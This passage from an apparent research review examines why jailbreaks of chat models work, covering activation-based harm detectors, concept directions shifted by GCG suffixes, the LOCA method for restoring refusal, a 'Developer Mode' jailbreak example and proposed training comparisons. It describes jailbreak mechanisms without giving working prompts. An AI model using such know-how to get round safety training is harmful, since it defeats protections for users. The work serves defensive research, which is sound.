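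Their detector is better evidence, because it has to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. It uses the model's internal activations and needs no further training. On one benchmark of adversarial prompts, it scored 0.976 with Gemma-2B, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.270 for using the model's own refusals as the detector. So Gemma-2B's activations often contain information about harm that doesn't lead to a refusal. The gain on Llama-2 was much smaller, from 0.581 to 0.649. On another set of attacks, the detector did slightly worse than the model's refusals (0.797 against 0.832).

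Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) studied GCG suffixes using 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts, such as honesty and deception, in *From Stories to Features*. They had language models write 1,000 stories about each side of a pair, and used the difference between the two sides' average activations as the direction for that pair. They then measured how adding a GCG suffix to a harmful request moved the activation at the last template token along each direction.

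On the three models Scherbakov and colleagues tested, the largest shifts were towards concepts such as generating harmful content, gaming a preference model and disclosing secrets. On Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher. They warn that a large shift along one direction may come from a related one, so the label alone isn't enough to show that the model treats the suffix as a code, much as in the Base64 attack. They had also chosen all 1,036 pairs for their relevance to AI safety and alignment, so the largest shifts were likely to have safety-related labels.

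They also tested the directions by pushing activations the opposite way. The table shows the average harmfulness of replies to the attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | No change | Random directions | Concept directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.377 | 0.079 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.340 | 0.332 | 0.201 |

On Qwen, random directions produced about a third of the reduction, so the attacks were partly vulnerable to any disturbance. On Llama, nearly all the reduction depended on the choice of direction, but the attacks remained fairly harmful. The models refused at most 0.6% of harmless requests on safety grounds, so the change did not simply make them refuse everything.

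### The smallest change that restores refusal

An average over many attacks can hide differences between them. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations* introduced LOCA, which explains one successful jailbreak at a time by searching for the smallest set of internal changes that makes the model refuse again.

LOCA starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. It matches each token of the jailbreak to a token of the original request, stretching or shrinking the request to the same length. Its possible changes each involve one token and one concept, which comes from a sparse autoencoder. To choose between them, it estimates how much each change would bring the model's prediction for the first token of the reply closer to its prediction for the original request:

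$$d(i, v) = \big(\nabla_{h_i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_o \,\|\, p_j) \cdot v\big)\,\big((h'_i - h_i) \cdot v\big).$$

Here $h_i$ is the jailbreak's activation at token $i$, $h'_i$ is the matching activation from the original request, $v$ is the concept's direction, and $p_o$ and $p_j$ are the two predictions. LOCA makes the change with the lowest $d$, then recalculates the estimates before choosing the next one, because one change can alter the effect of another, as with suffix tokens.

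The attacks came from a collection of 10,800 prompts produced by 35 jailbreak methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA restored refusal with six to eight changes on average in early layers, while two earlier methods generally failed even after 20. On Gemma-3-27B, it restored refusal with about nine changes, but only from layer 36 onwards. In Llama's early layers, the changes were mostly at tokens in the user's message, but in the middle layers they shifted towards template tokens and punctuation. The same attack can therefore appear to depend on different tokens in different layers.

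In one example, a readable jailbreak told Llama to act in a "Developer Mode", and two changes in layer 11 restored refusal. One strengthened a concept related to harmful requests at a template token, and the other weakened a concept related to harmless coding questions at a punctuation mark. This suggests that the model had partly treated the request as a programming question. In layer 3, the explanation needed five changes and made less sense, because the last one strengthened a concept that usually responds to harmless questions.

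A change can restore refusal without reversing what the attack did. For example, adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even questions about yoga. LOCA reduces this risk by copying values from the original request, but it would be useful to check whether the same changes make the model refuse harmless prompts. The main experiments may also count some compliant replies as refusals, because a reply counted if its first token matched that of the original refusal, and both refusals and compliant replies can begin with "I".

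Token matching also complicates attribution to a suffix. LOCA stretches the original request to cover the whole jailbreak, so a suffix token may receive an activation from a word in the harmful request. If refusal returns, that activation may be the cause, even if the suffix token contributed nothing to the jailbreak. Other ways of matching tokens gave similar results overall, but that doesn't show that any particular token was important.

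### What a token score leaves open

If a perfect attribution method showed that the seventh token of a suffix was responsible for most of a jailbreak, that would explain only one output of one trained model. There would still be three obstacles to drawing a conclusion about training from this result.

The token might work only in combination with others. In the earlier three-token example, C scored highest but had no effect without A or B. Training a model to resist C wouldn't help if the attacker could find another combination, and C might be harmless in most of the text where it appears.

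Different tokens can also have the same effect inside a model. For example, separately built suffixes activated the same neurons in the text classifiers, and Ball and colleagues' results suggest something similar for chat models. A list of the most important tokens may therefore mostly describe what each search happened to find, whereas a vulnerability that remains after training should show up across many suffixes.

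Finally, different kinds of safety training could lead to the same token scores. One model's training might cover every kind of text but change only the first few words of its replies. Another model might learn to refuse at any point in a reply, but from training only on requests in ordinary English. The same suffix might break both models, with the same leave-one-out score for every token, even though the first needs training that changes more of each reply and the second needs training on more kinds of text.

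*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) found that jailbreaks greatly reduced the influence of the eight attention heads most important to safety in Llama-2, and concluded that training creates a vulnerability by concentrating safety in a few heads. The measurement alone doesn't establish that conclusion, which also requires testing the same attacks on a model whose training spread safety over more heads, to see whether they work less well.

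### A design that would bear on training

To learn what training contributes, researchers could compute the same attribution for the same suffix on several versions of one model. These should include the base model, a version trained only to follow instructions, the standard safety-trained version, and versions with different safety training. The instruction-only version is needed because chat training changes much more than safety behavior.

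The table gives invented leave-one-out scores for two tokens, with the log-odds of the target opening as the outcome.

| Model version | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Instructions only | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Usual safety training | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Safety training with more varied text | 1.5 | 0.2 |

In the model with the usual safety training, tokens A and B look equally important. But A makes the opening more likely in every version of the model, so its effect comes from what the model learned before safety training. B matters only after the usual safety training, and it loses most of its effect when that training covers more kinds of text. We would expect this pattern from mismatched generalisation.

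Each explanation corresponds to a different change in training:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Scores rise with more instruction training and the same safety training |
| Mismatched generalisation | Scores fall after safety training on other unreadable text |
| Shallow alignment | After training on refusals that begin late in a reply, tokens still affect the opening but not the full answer |
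| Suppression of the refusal direction | High-scoring tokens lower the refusal signal in every version that refuses, and restoring the signal stops the attack |

The last explanation could be true together with any of the others, because it concerns the mechanism and not its origin in training.

One difficulty with the comparison is that a base model often answers harmful requests without a suffix, so no token can raise its judged success rate by much. Measuring the log-odds of the response's opening instead avoids most of this problem. Base models also haven't learned the chat template, so at least one test should give all versions the same plain format. If researchers build every suffix on the usual safety-trained model, its tokens will naturally matter most there, so they should build suffixes on each version and test them on the others. They would also need to repeat each kind of training,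 since two runs with the same data can differ, and this would take much more compute than computing the scores.

No study found so far does all this for jailbreak suffixes. The closest token-level work is a pruning experiment by Rakotonirina and colleagues, in which prompts for an instruction-tuned OLMo model had fewer removable tokens than prompts for its base model. But the experiment used separately built prompts for each model, and the target text was harmless.

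*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) varied the training. It used a deliberately simple test in which a safe model never outputs the word "purple". Successful GCG suffixes generally became harder to find as models received more training against this output. On Llama-2-Chat, the search used 50-token suffixes against one kind of fine-tuning and 200-token suffixes against another. These results don't show whether the same tokens matter in each version of the model, and suffixes of such different lengths would be difficult to compare.

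Qi and colleagues come closest to testing an explanation by changing the training. They trained a model on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal. After this training, more of the model's difference from the base model appeared in later parts of the reply, and the model was more resistant to several attacks, including adversarial suffixes. However, they scored positions in the reply rather than tokens in the suffix.

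Some of the tools for the full comparison already exist. Scherbakov and colleagues built their concept directions for both the base and instruction-tuned versions of three model families, but studied GCG only on the tuned versions. Measuring the same suffixes on the base versions would show which shifts depend on chat training.

### Ruling out explanations and choosing interventions

Few explanations in science rest on a single decisive experiment, and attributions can still help rule out some explanations of why safety training fails. Such an explanation usually implies something about the trained model that researchers can check without retraining it. For example, if unusual text were enough to avoid a refusal, random suffixes would work, and if suffixes hid the topic of a request, they should transfer best between similar requests. The evidence goes against both explanations, although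 the random-suffix test covers only one small model.

Token scores could also test narrower explanations. If a suffix succeeds because of one fragment that resembles an instruction, deleting that fragment should stop the attack, and deleting other tokens should matter much less. The deletion studies found that most tokens are hard to remove without weakening the attack, so this explanation is unlikely for the average suffix, though it could still be right for a particular one.

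Attributions can also suggest what to change. The work on template tokens led to a defence that weakens a few strong contributions, and the surviving harm signals led Yin and colleagues to develop a detector. Neither method requires a theory of training. Developers could also use the results to choose a new kind of training, then check whether it has the predicted effect.

A change in training can work for reasons other than the one that inspired it. The model that Qi and colleagues trained on late refusals might have become more robust because it learned to refuse later in a reply, or because it saw more varied safety data. Training another model on the same number of additional refusals, all beginning at the first word of the reply, would help distinguish the two. If that model resisted suffixes just as well, correcting shallow alignment would not explain the improvement.
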